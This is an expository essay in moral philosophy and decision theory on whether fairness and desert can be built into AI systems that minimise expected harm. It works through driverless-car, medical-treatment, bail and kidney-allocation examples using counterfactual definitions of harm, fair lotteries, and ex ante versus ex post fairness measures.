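# Can fairness and desert be encoded in AI decision procedures that minimise expected harm?

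## Expected harm and how a machine calculates it

To calculate an option's expected harm, one lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the badness of each by its probability, and adds the products. Risk analysts have long compared large dangers in this way. A reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people carries an expected loss of one life, and its managers can weigh the price of a safety improvement against that figure. Computers now do similar calculations for decisions about particular people, such as which way a car should swerve, which patient should get the bed in intensive care, or whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail.

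A machine that always takes the option with the lowest expected harm is useful because it can count everyone's injuries, it always has a recommendation, and an investigator can retrace its arithmetic after an accident. But the total doesn't show who suffers the harm, what they did beforehand, what others owed them, or whether they had a fair chance of escaping. Most people think these things matter. Fairness concerns how harms and chances are distributed among people who each have a claim, meaning a reason to give them something that is owed to them in particular. Desert means meriting a treatment because of something one did or is. It is hard to say whether, and in what form, a procedure that adds up harm can include these notions.

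In symbols, the expected harm of an option a is

EH(a) = Σ P(o | a) × h(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the machine takes the option, and h(o) is the harm in that outcome. The machine works out EH for every option open to it and takes the smallest. EH is then its objective, the quantity that its builders have set it to minimise.

### Two motorcyclists

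Suppose a self-driving car cannot stop and must hit one of two motorcyclists. One wears a helmet and would die with probability 0.3 if hit. The other has no helmet and would die with probability 0.6. (These probabilities are assumed for illustration.) If a death counts as 1 and survival as 0, the expected harm is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 for hitting the rider with the helmet and 0.6 for hitting the other. A car that minimises expected harm therefore hits the rider with the helmet. If the scale also counts injuries, and every survivor suffers one a tenth as bad as death, the totals become 0.37 and 0.64 and the car makes the same choice.

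The fairness objection is that both riders have an equal claim not to be hit, but the car puts all the danger on one of them and gives her no chance of being spared. The desert objection is that the helmeted rider took care and the other did not, so if either rider deserves the worse treatment, it is not her. A coin toss would answer the fairness objection, but the desert objection would still apply, at least in the half of cases where she loses the toss. Always steering at the bareheaded rider would answer the desert objection but not the fairness one.

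People often add that the policy gives riders a reason not to wear helmets. A minimiser that considers long-term effects can account for this by adding the later deaths of riders who stopped wearing helmets to the policy's expected harm. Fairness and desert are harder to account for, because they would give the helmeted rider a grievance even if nobody else changed their habits.

### Systems that work this way

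Software that plans a vehicle's movements comes closest to the textbook calculation of expected harm. A 2015 Google patent describes a car that has stopped behind a truck and cannot see the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view, but with a small risk of hitting a vehicle its sensors have missed. The software multiplies the value of each good or bad result by its likelihood and compares the totals.

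In hospitals and courts the calculation is usually less complete. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pattern, in which a risk score gives the probability of a bad outcome, such as illness or rearrest, if nobody intervenes. Officials then treat a high enough score as a reason to intervene, by admitting the patient to intensive care or setting cash bail. Scores that rank patients for organs or inform parole boards are similar. The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions provide to judges, uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. It produces a rating from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for the risk of violence. A local framework converts these into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring.

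Such a score is only one of the quantities needed to minimise expected harm. The calculation also requires the probability of rearrest if the judge sets bail, and an estimate of the harm that detention does to the defendant, which none of the three ratings measures. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four groups by how they would act under each decision: those who would reoffend only if the judge did not set bail, those who would reoffend only if the judge did, those who would reoffend either way, and those who would not reoffend in either case. A high score cannot show whether bail would stop a defendant from reoffending or make no difference.

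### Procedures and standards

"Minimise expected harm" can be a method for making decisions or a view about what makes them right. The view about rightness is a form of consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines, for acts, as the position that an act's rightness depends only on its consequences or on those of something related to it, such as a general rule. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics of the theory repeatedly confused a decision procedure with an account of what makes acts right. They took the practical difficulty of applying the theory case by case as a refutation, but Bales held that this difficulty is an objection only to using the theory as a decision procedure.

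*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the simplest version of act-consequentialism as supplying both the criterion of rightness and the everyday method of making decisions, but the two can differ. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, the philosopher Hooker holds that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate. Hooker adds that this can cause trouble for those who deny rules any part in the criterion of rightness. For example, a car might follow its makers' instructions exactly and still act wrongly by the makers' own criterion.

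A designer may forbid the car to take helmets into account either because they believe fairness matters for its own sake, or because they believe only harm matters and that cars with this rule do less harm over the years. We therefore can't tell from a fairness rule in a machine which moral theory is behind it, and a proof that fairness can be encoded would not show that fairness reduces to the prevention of harm.

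### Four ways of encoding a moral notion

A designer who wants the car to respect something besides the total has four main devices.

One way to encode desert is to put a weight in the objective. Suppose harm to a rider who took precautions counts w times as much as other harm. The car turns away from the helmeted rider when her weighted risk of death, 0.3w, exceeds the other rider's 0.6, so w must be above 2. A weighted harm can still be outweighed. With w at 3, the car would go back to hitting the helmeted rider if a better helmet brought her risk of death below 0.2. Somebody must also choose w, and the ordinary notion of desert provides little basis for choosing between 3 and 5.

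A constraint, by contrast, is a condition that an option must meet to be considered at all, however well it scores. A ban on steering at people because of their precautions would rule out swerving into the helmeted rider before the car compared expected harms. Constraints can also rule out every option. "Expose nobody to more than a 0.2 chance of death" excludes both options here, so the car needs a further instruction, because simply stopping is often unsafe on a fast road.

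Under a priority rule, a lower-ranked consideration counts only when the higher-ranked ones are tied. If expected harm ranks first and fairness second, fairness affects the decision only when the options have exactly equal expected harm. Even a difference between 0.30 and 0.31 rules it out. If the order is reversed, expected harm matters only when the options are equally fair. Priority rules also give odd results under uncertainty. A car that ranks avoiding a collision above reducing its severity will accelerate for a one-in-a-hundred chance of slipping past another vehicle, rather than brake and collide at low speed.

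Finally, the designer can leave fairness undefined and train a model on people's verdicts about many cases, then use it to judge new ones. But nobody can tell from the model why it reached a verdict, and its verdicts on unfamiliar cases depend on how its training generalises.

### Harm needs a baseline

All four devices take the harm figures, the h(o) in the formula, as given, but these figures can't simply be measured. Calling an outcome a harm means comparing it with how the person was before, how she would otherwise have been, or how she could reasonably expect to be. If I keep golf clubs that I might have given to a friend, he is worse off than if I had given them to him, yet few would say that I harmed him.

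Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a definition meant for machines as well as courts. It starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables together with equations that fix the value of each from the values of others. One variable, O, stands for the outcome. A function u gives the person's wellbeing in each outcome, and a number d, the "default utility", serves as the baseline. An event X = x that leads to outcome o harms the person if

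- u(o) < d, and
- there are an alternative x′ and an outcome o′ such that X = x rather than X = x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

This means that the person ends up below the baseline, and that they got this outcome rather than a better one because the event happened instead of something else that could have.

Under this definition, an event can cause an outcome that would have happened without it. Suppose a heart attack kills a man a millisecond before a cannonball strikes him. The heart attack caused his death, even though the cannonball would have killed him otherwise. The definition handles this case by letting us hold other actual facts fixed when we check whether he would have died without the heart attack. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball killed nobody and remove the heart attack, the man lives, so the heart attack counts as the cause.

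Whether an act counts as harm can depend on the baseline, d. Suppose a diner leaves a waiter no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, it is natural to set d at the waiter's wellbeing with a tip, so the diner has harmed him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, d is the waiter's wellbeing without one, so the diner has only failed to do him a favour. The act, the causal structure and the waiter's preferences can be the same in both places, but d differs because of what people in each place may expect of one another.

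Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the yes-or-no definition into an amount:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

where o′ is whichever causally relevant alternative makes the figure largest. Let the bill be $100, the customary tip 20%, and the waiter's wellbeing the tip divided by 100, so that d = 0.2. If Alice has only $5 on her, leaving $5 does no harm, since she could do no better, and leaving $1 does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip from $20 up does no harm, though $30 would be best for the waiter, and a tip of $5 does a harm of 0.15. Set d to 0 and every one of these harms vanishes.

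Expected harm is the sum of the harm in each possible situation multiplied by the probability of that situation. Harm is measured against a baseline level of wellbeing, and the choice of baseline can reverse a decision. Suppose a doctor can either prescribe a medication that keeps a patient stable at a wellbeing of 0.5, or operate, which restores full health (1) but kills with a small probability p. Against a baseline of full health, the medication has an expected harm of about 0.5 and surgery has one of at most p, so a machine that minimises expected harm selects surgery. But suppose the patient has lived with the medication for years and regards 0.5 as normal. Against that baseline, the medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so the machine selects the medication.

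The list of alternatives matters as much as the baseline. Beckers and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that meets a stationary vehicle on a highway. Its maker assumes that drivers need ten seconds to take over, and the crash is eight seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, its driver. Doing nothing would have injured him far more. If the model contains only those two options, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, a term they reserve for cases in which the alternative would not have left the victim even worse off. Bob replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model also includes the alert, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows exactly where the maker and Bob disagree, but it does not settle the dispute, and Beckers and colleagues do not expect it to.

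### The two treatments

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) introduced a small medical case that shows how widely two careful definitions of harm can differ. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

The model used by Richens and colleagues gives each patient three independent traits. Half of the patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. A patient given Treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient given Treatment 2 dies only if she is allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80%, and a machine that compares only outcomes cannot distinguish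 between them. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues explain the preference by comparing each treatment with a default action, here no treatment. A treatment harms a patient who dies after it and would have lived without it. Treatment 1 harms nobody, since everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms the patients who are both allergic and robust, who make up 10% of all patients (0.2 × 0.5).

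From the same facts, Beckers and colleagues calculate harm of 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. They take being cured as the baseline and compare each treatment with all the other options. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die after Treatment 1, 16 were not allergic to Treatment 2 and would have survived it, so Treatment 1 harmed them. The other four would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 2 itself kills all 20 of the patients who die after it, including those whom the disease would otherwise have killed, just as the heart attack kills the man in the path of the cannonball.

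| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Dead who would have lived untreated (Richens and colleagues) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Dead who would have lived under some other option | 16 | 16 | 46 |
| Deaths that the choice caused, with cure as baseline (Beckers and colleagues) | 16 | 20 | 46 |

The third line of figures, which neither side uses, compares each treatment with every alternative and counts only the deaths of patients who would otherwise have lived. On this count the two treatments are equal at 16. The entire gap between 16 and 20 comes from four patients who would have died under any choice, and from the judgement that it matters whether the doctor or the disease killed them.

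### The dispute over the baseline

Beckers and colleagues base their main objection on the column for no treatment. If doing nothing is the default, a doctor who treats nobody causes no harm, even though 50 patients in 100 die and treatment could have saved most of them. A machine that minimised this kind of harm would choose no treatment over Treatment 2, which they say is at odds with "established medical practice".

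The objection is decisive against a machine that only minimises harm, but the machine Richens and colleagues propose maximises expected wellbeing minus λ times expected harm, where λ is a weight for harm aversion. They prove that the gain in expected wellbeing from any action over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so a plain maximiser (λ = 0) will always accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. With a positive λ, the machine requires more than one unit of benefit for each unit of harm. Here, no treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the machine withholds Treatment 2 only when λ is above 3. This gives some protection, but not much. In their study of aripiprazole doses, Richens and colleagues try values of 10 and 100 for λ and consider large values suitable for medicine.

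Richens and colleagues also reply that the default need not be inaction. The person asking the question has to supply it. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is to leave the patient alone, so walking on does no harm, though it may be wrong for other reasons. For a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1, the default is Treatment 1. Measured against that, leaving everybody untreated harms the 30 in 100 who are neither robust nor resistant. Beckers and colleagues object that if a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the calculated harm is zero, because the action and the default are the same. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone who wants to know whether the drug itself did harm should compare it with no drug.

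They also have counterexamples. In one, Alice keeps her golf clubs, as she has every right to do. She doesn't know that Eve is planning to rob Bob and wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. To count the robbery as a harm, Beckers and colleagues must set the baseline above Bob's wellbeing after the robbery. But then Alice's keeping her clubs also meets both conditions, so she too counts as having harmed Bob.

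The two sides agree on the point that matters most to a designer, which is that the designer chooses the baseline. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for setting the default utility and regard the freedom to choose it as a feature, while Richens and colleagues leave the default action to the practitioner. Either way, the choice builds judgements about what a person may expect, and what others owe her, into the calculation from the start. For instance, if the baseline is everyone's present state of health, a system that minimises expected harm will not kill a healthy stranger for his organs, a verdict that people more often attribute to rights.

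A machine can still do needless harm if it is trained on feedback from patients and doctors who mark down deaths by treatment more than deaths by disease. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this can happen with any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. There is always some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the machine's best policy does needless harm by their definition, even if it trains again in the new circumstances. The feedback records who died after which treatment, and different causes can produce the same record.

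Harm defined by what would otherwise have happened is hard to measure, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, work through a trial in which 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without. Those figures are consistent with the treatment harming nobody or harming 21% of patients. With λ at 2, the harm-averse rule recommends treatment only if it harms fewer than 14%, so the trial data alone are not enough to apply the rule. Watson and Beckers add hypothetical data on patients outside the trial and assume that treatment never lowers anyone's probability of recovery. Together these reduce the maximum share harmed to 11.5%, so the rule recommends treatment. They expressly set aside the objection to using "no treatment" as the default.

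A moving baseline can also make comparisons of harm circular. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes a tuberculosis case in which strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, yet no treatment leaves at least two-thirds better off than weak antibiotics. A hospital that reduced harm at each step would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and end with a treatment more harmful than none. The circle arises because each comparison takes the current treatment as its baseline. With one baseline for all comparisons, every treatment gets a single number, so the treatments can be ranked consistently.

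Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend such preferences more generally. They prove that weighing what would have happened satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that the preferences range over everything that could have happened and not only over what did. They also take up a case that critics had used to make the approach look absurd, in which a player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the lives that the safer gun saves count for only half, the calculation favours the more dangerous gun. Koch and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a bail hearing, where 6/7 of defendants avoid rearrest with cash bail and 5/6 do with release. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes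 one for about 12%. A judge who counts the prevented rearrests at half, because state coercion needs a stronger justification than leaving people alone, will release the defendants. This no longer looks absurd, because release leaves the defendant alone, an option that the player choosing between guns does not have.

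## Fairness between individuals

The complaint on behalf of the helmeted rider was that her claim to be spared is as good as the other rider's. On the philosopher John Broome's influential account, fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Not every reason to give somebody a thing is a claim. If a surgeon and a retired clerk need a kidney equally badly, the lives the surgeon would go on to save are a reason to prefer the surgeon, but it does not follow that the hospital owes the surgeon more than it owes the clerk.

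*How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) illustrates the idea with a debtor. Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. The two claims are equally strong, since Romeo made a promise to each man, but they differ in amount. If he pays Abram 10 and Benvolio 30, each gets half of his money back, which is fair. An equal split would repay Abram in full and Benvolio only a third, so fairness is not the same as equality. Fairness also differs from doing the most good. If Benvolio is rich and Abram is about to lose his home, giving Abram all 40 might do the most good, even though Romeo owes him only half that. Claims can also differ in strength. If Anna has spent one day a week on a joint project and Beta three, and the project is now worth 20, Anna's fair share is 5 and Beta's is 15.

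Fairness in Broome's sense is purely comparative. Romeo would be just as fair if he paid out 5 and 15 and kept the other 20. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that candidates who all get the same have received perfect fairness, even if they get nothing. A hospital that destroyed a kidney which two patients needed equally would therefore treat them fairly. Broome thinks that people ought to satisfy claims, but for reasons other than fairness. Hooker and several others think that leaving claims unsatisfied is itself unfair, and Wintein and Heilmann propose a rule that puts satisfying what is owed as far as possible first and respects proportion within that limit. On either view, a machine that only equalises the satisfaction of claims has no instruction against waste.

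When a good cannot be divided, as with a kidney, Broome proposes a lottery in which each person's chance of receiving it is proportional to the strength of their claim, so that the chance substitutes for a share of the good.

### Two policies with the same total

Suppose a government must choose between two policies. The first will certainly kill Bob and endanger nobody else. The second gives each of 1,000 people, including Bob, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Both have an expected harm of one death, since 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. A machine that minimises expected harm would therefore rank them equally, and if each person's risk under the second policy rose to 1.01 in 1,000, it would select the first policy and kill Bob. Yet all 1,000 people have an equal claim not to be killed, and only the second policy treats those claims equally.

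Ties of this kind can arise in real policy debates. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) points out that many debates about risk begin after officials have cut the total risk to a roughly fixed level. In a military draft, for example, the size of the army fixes the sum of everyone's chances of being called up, so people who disagree about how to distribute those chances cannot resolve the disagreement by comparing totals.

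### Diamond's coin

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with a theorem about gambles. Expected utility theory values a gamble using the formula for expected harm, but with the value of each outcome in place of its harm. Suppose individual wellbeing and moral value both follow this theory, and whatever is better for everyone is better overall. Then, as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states the theorem, one gamble is better than another exactly when its sum of individual utilities is higher.

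Peter Diamond replied with an argument in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob equally need a hospital's only kidney and would benefit equally from it.

1. Giving the kidney to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. Call the value of either outcome 1.
2. By expected utility theory, the value of tossing a coin for it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.
3. So the toss is exactly as good as giving the kidney to Ann outright.
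4. But the toss is better, because it gives Bob a chance too.

Step 3 follows from the earlier steps and contradicts step 4, so anyone who accepts steps 1 and 4 must give up expected utility theory, at least for outcomes described in this way. The theorem's sum of utilities leads to the same conclusion as step 3. Segal compares the totals in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, and each is 1: 1 + 0 if Ann gets the good, 0 + 1 if Bob does, and ½ + ½ with the coin. Expected harm adds up in the same way, with the harm falling on whoever doesn't get the good.

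The independence axiom is the assumption that fails. For coin tosses, it states that if X is at least as good as Y, then a toss between Z and X is at least as good as a toss between Z and Y. Suppose X is "Bob gets the kidney", Y and Z are both "Ann gets the kidney", and the two outcomes are equally good. The axiom then implies that a toss between Ann and Bob is only as good as giving Ann the kidney whichever way the coin lands. The axiom is attractive because the coin lands on only one side, and what would have happened on the other seems irrelevant. People who favour the toss disagree, because they think it more acceptable for Bob to go without on heads if he would have had the kidney on tails.

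Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, proved that even a very weak concern for fair chances conflicts with the independence axiom. They study one person's preferences over money for herself and one other person. Suppose Carol slightly prefers $8 for herself and $5 for Dan to $7 each. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether they get the split she chooses. On tails they do, but on heads Carol gets $1,000 and Dan gets nothing. She may now choose $7 each, since Dan already bears the risk of a terrible deal on heads. Independence rules this out because the heads outcome is the same in both gambles. The proof assumes only that Carol can rank all the options and that independence holds for fair coins. It needs no particular utility function, and a single preference like Carol's is enough for the conflict.

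So a designer who penalises unequal outcomes will not thereby produce fair chances. Fudenberg and Levine check five well-known models of social preference, including one in which people dislike having either more or less than others. None of them favours fair chances when expected utility theory is used to extend it to gambles. In the kidney case, for example, Ann and Bob end up equally far apart whether or not the hospital tosses a coin, so the penalty is the same.

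They also prove that a concern for fair results has a limit. Suppose Carol would rather that she and Dan both win $1 or both win nothing than that only one of them wins. If Dan wins on heads, she then prefers to win on heads too. If her preferences between gambles on her own money do not depend on which side of the coin Dan wins on, she must still prefer to win on heads when Dan wins on tails, so she prefers opposite luck to shared luck. This is a contradiction if her preferences are transitive and she does not care about heads and tails as such. An agent that cares about shared outcomes therefore cannot evaluate risks to one person without considering what happens to the others at the same time.

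### Replies to Diamond

Harsanyi denied that the toss has any moral value of its own. However the coin lands, one patient gets the kidney and the other does not, just as if the hospital had chosen. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, gives an argument for this view. It starts with a device that has the winner's name written on it. Using the device amounts to giving the kidney to the person named, and an impartial judge will think it equally good whether that is Ann or Bob. It should make no difference if nobody can read the name. A coin is such a device, because the way it leaves the thumb already settles how it will land. Someone who knew everything would see one winner and one loser in every version, and an impartial judge can reach the same verdict without knowing who they are.

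The argument's weak point is how Ann's name got onto the device. Fleurbaey grants that the toss is better if Ann would otherwise win for a reason such as being the niece of the king's butler, so he adds the assumption that an earlier toss picked her. He thereby concedes much of Diamond's point, because he admits that how Ann was chosen can matter even when the result is the same. The argument does show that a new toss is unnecessary if an impartial process has already made the selection.

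Broome's reply keeps the independence axiom and describes the outcomes more fully. "Bob loses a fair toss" and "Bob never had a chance" are different outcomes, and only the second is unfair. If going without the kidney counts as a harm of 1 and the unfairness as 0.1, then giving the kidney to Ann outright has an expected harm of 1.1, while tossing a coin has an expected harm of 1. A harm minimiser will therefore toss the coin, and this no longer breaks the axiom because the toss has different outcomes from giving the kidney outright to either person.

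This reply is easy to program, but Fleurbaey notes that the axiom "loses its bite" once outcomes include their own history. A hospital that tossed coins on weekdays and picked favourites at weekends could also claim to satisfy it, by treating weekend outcomes as different. The axiom rules something out only after somebody has decided which differences count and by how much. In the kidney case that decision is the figure of 0.1, which the axiom does not justify. A further, technical difficulty is that standard versions of the theory rank each outcome as if a person could have it for certain, but nobody can be certain to lose a fair toss.

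Another objection is that a preference for tossing leads to inconsistency over time. Suppose Ann wins the toss. The hospital can now give her the kidney or toss again, and if tossing was fairer a minute ago, it still seems fairer now. A hospital that reasoned this way would never stop tossing. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, answer that another toss would be unfair. If the hospital tosses again whenever Ann wins the first toss, her overall chance falls to a quarter and Bob's rises to three quarters.

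They also discuss a harder case, in which a planner can either give a good to Rosa or toss a coin between Ben and Gail, with a small loss to whoever receives it. Half a chance for each of two people may seem fairer than certainty for one. But once the coin has landed, only one person can benefit, and giving the good to Rosa would avoid the loss. A planner who considers only future outcomes will therefore give it to Rosa despite the toss, and one who foresees this will not toss at all. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the chance was itself a benefit to Ben and Gail, and that ignoring the result would take it away from them, so the planner has a reason to honour the toss. A program can do so only if it records that it held a lottery. If it recalculates the best allocation every hour from the patients' current condition alone, it will discard the lottery's result.

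Bradley and Stefánsson hold, more generally, that a 50% chance of a good is often worth more than half as much as the good itself. If each patient values the kidney at 1 and a 50% chance of it at 0.7, the toss provides 1.4 in total and giving the kidney to Ann provides 1, so a planner who simply adds up benefits will toss. This approach relaxes expected utility theory for individuals and needs no separate term for fairness. But the result depends on how people value risk. Under some theories of risk aversion, a cautious patient could value a 50% chance of the kidney at only 0.25. If both patients did, the toss would provide 0.5, and the same planner would give the kidney to Ann outright. If patients differ in their attitudes to risk, the planner may also have to give better odds to those who enjoy taking chances. People who favour the toss do not usually ask first how Ann and Bob feel about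 risk, which suggests that they favour it because the two claims are equal.

### Fair chances and fair results

Ex ante fairness concerns people's chances before anyone knows the outcome, and ex post fairness concerns what they end up with. Fleurbaey distinguishes them using three lotteries for Ann and Bob, where 1 is a good result and 0 a bad one.

We can score a distribution by averaging the square roots of each person's benefit and squaring the result. The score is the level of benefit that would be as good as the actual distribution if both people had it. If both people get 1, the score is 1, but if one gets 1 and the other gets 0, it is 0.25, half their average benefit. The square root is one of many curves that penalise inequality. The ex ante score applies this formula to each person's expected benefit. The ex post score applies it to each possible outcome and then takes the expected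 value, which is the kind of measure Fleurbaey defends.

| | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Lottery 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 1 |
| Tails | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Expected total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante score | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ex post score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that Lottery 1 is the worst and Lottery 3 the best, but all three have the same expected total. The ex ante score does not count the advantage of sharing the same fate, and the ex post score does not count the advantage of a fair toss. Averaging the two scores gives the intuitive order. Fudenberg and Levine also capture both kinds of fairness by mixing two criteria, but this requires giving up the independence axiom.

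Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) argue in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* that such mixed criteria also typically combine the problems of both approaches. An ex ante planner may choose an option that turns out worse however the coin lands, as when Ben or Gail gets a slightly smaller good than Rosa would have had. An ex post planner may overrule a choice that everybody wants. Suppose two people have 50 each and both want to toss a coin that will leave one with 110 and the other with nothing, so that each expects 55. The ex post score falls from 50 to 27.5, so the planner forbids the bet. Fleurbaey defends this kind of interference, arguing that one of them is bound to lose and agrees only because he doesn't know it will be him.

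Measures like the ex post score can also depend on people the decision does not affect. To choose between treatments for two patients, the machine may need data on how well off everyone else is, including, in principle, people who have died.

Not everyone prefers a shared fate when lives are at stake, either. If 0 means death, Lottery 3 carries an even chance that both people die, and many would rather accept one certain death. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob each face an independent 50% risk of death. The chances of zero, one and two deaths are 25%, 50% and 25%. Compared with one certain death, this moves 25 percentage points to "nobody dies" and 25 to "both die". Moving from the independent risks to Lottery 3 makes the same change again. A planner who applies expected utility theory to the number of deaths, and prefers the independent risks to one certain death, must therefore prefer Lottery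 3 to the independent risks.

A government can spread a risk equally over 1,000 people in at least two ways. If it draws one victim by lot, exactly one person dies. If each person instead faces an independent 1 in 1,000 risk, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that one person does and a 26% chance that more than one does. Everyone has the same chance of dying under both methods, so a designer who requires only equal chances still has to choose between them.

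Fleurbaey also uses the distinction to explain why people will spend more to rescue a few identified victims than to prevent a larger number of future deaths. Suppose ten trapped miners each have a 50% chance of dying and 990 other workers each have a 1% chance. A rescue that cuts each miner's risk by ten percentage points saves one life on average. Safety work that cuts every other worker's risk by 0.2 points saves almost two. But the rescue narrows the gap between the miners' risk and the other workers' risk, so a machine with a strong enough ex ante term will choose it, and about one more person will die on average.

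### Encoding fairness between individuals

The simplest method is to draw lots when claims are equal and the options have the same expected harm. Exact ties are rare, so the designer must also decide how much extra harm to accept for the sake of equal chances. If a kidney would give Ann ten more years of life and Bob nine, tossing a coin loses half a year of life on average compared with giving it to Ann. Broome's lottery would also adjust each person's odds to the strength of their claim, an idea that others have applied to road users, but somebody must then measure that strength. A lottery treats equal claims equally, though the loser gets nothing beyond the chance of winning.

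Giving extra weight to the worst off does more for people who end up badly, but its effect depends on whether the designer applies it to final results or to expected benefits. Fudenberg and Levine consider a rule that takes the square root of each person's payoff and adds the roots. Applied to final results, the rule scores giving Ann the kidney and tossing a coin equally, at 1. Applied to expected benefits, it still scores giving Ann the kidney at 1 but scores the toss at about 1.4. An instruction to "give priority to the worst off" therefore leaves open whether fair chances should count at all. The designer must also choose how steeply the weight rises. At the extreme, only the worst-off person counts, and the machine will refuse any benefit to others that makes that person even slightly worse off. The worst-off person also may not have the strongest claim, as when a poor man asks for money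 that Romeo owes to a rich one.

Probability weighting is the psychological tendency to act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Heidari and colleagues replace each person's risk p with a perceived risk w(p) and look for the way of distributing one unit of harm that minimises the sum of perceived risks. For a standard family of weighting curves, they prove that the sum is always smallest when two people each face a half chance of the harm and everyone else faces none.

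With one curve from the family, w(p) = exp(−√(−ln p)), a certain death for Bob scores 1 and a toss between two people scores 0.87. Spreading the risk over 1,000 people scores 72, because each of them overestimates a tiny risk. A machine that minimised perceived harm would therefore kill Bob rather than hold an equal lottery among 1,000 people, although fairness recommends the lottery.

Heidari and colleagues use the model to explain policies and explicitly do not offer it as advice. They apply it to the American draft, which once left men uncertain from age 18 to 26. The government later concentrated the risk on men in the year they were 20, with a lottery by birthday, partly because the long uncertainty was itself a burden. Expected harm omits this burden unless the designer adds it. But reducing it does not require unequal chances. A government could draw two names from the 1,000, tell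 the other 998 that they are safe, and then toss a coin to choose between the two. Everyone would start with the same 1 in 1,000 chance, and most people would stop worrying after the first draw.

Beckers and colleagues also allow probability weights in their measure of harm, and their examples show how hard it would be to choose those weights. In one, a trip in a driverless car at the speed limit carries a one in a million risk of death, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. On their figures, minimising expected harm means choosing the slower speed. Most buyers prefer the faster one, and a weighting that treats such small risks as zero would allow it. Yet after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans overestimated the risk of flying and drove instead, which led to more deaths. Researchers can use experiments to estimate how people perceive a risk, but someone still has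 to decide whether a machine's weights should reproduce people's errors.

Beckers and colleagues address fairness directly by proposing a penalty for disproportionate harm. The designer lists in advance the groups that a policy must not single out. The machine adds up everyone's expected harm, then adds a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than a threshold β. A group can be a single person, and they suggest that the list might include every set of up to five people.

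Suppose each of the 1,000 people is on the list and β is 0.4. Killing Bob gives him a harm of 1 against an average of 0.001, so the penalty applies. Spreading the risk gives everyone a harm of 0.001, so no penalty applies. The rule also favours the toss for the kidney. Giving the kidney to Ann leaves Bob with a harm of 1 against an average of 0.5, while the toss leaves both patients at 0.5. The rule gives Diamond's verdict without a description of how the toss took place.

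The rule is sensitive to the values of α and β. A coin toss between two of the 1,000 people gives each of them a risk of 0.5, which incurs the penalty if β is 0.4 but not if it is 0.6. α is the number of extra expected deaths the machine will accept to avoid singling somebody out. If spreading the risk would kill two people on average, the machine will still prefer it to killing Bob whenever α is above 1. With a very large α, the machine prefers any policy that singles nobody out to any policy that does. If every option singles somebody out, they all incur the same penalty, and the machine chooses by total expected deaths.

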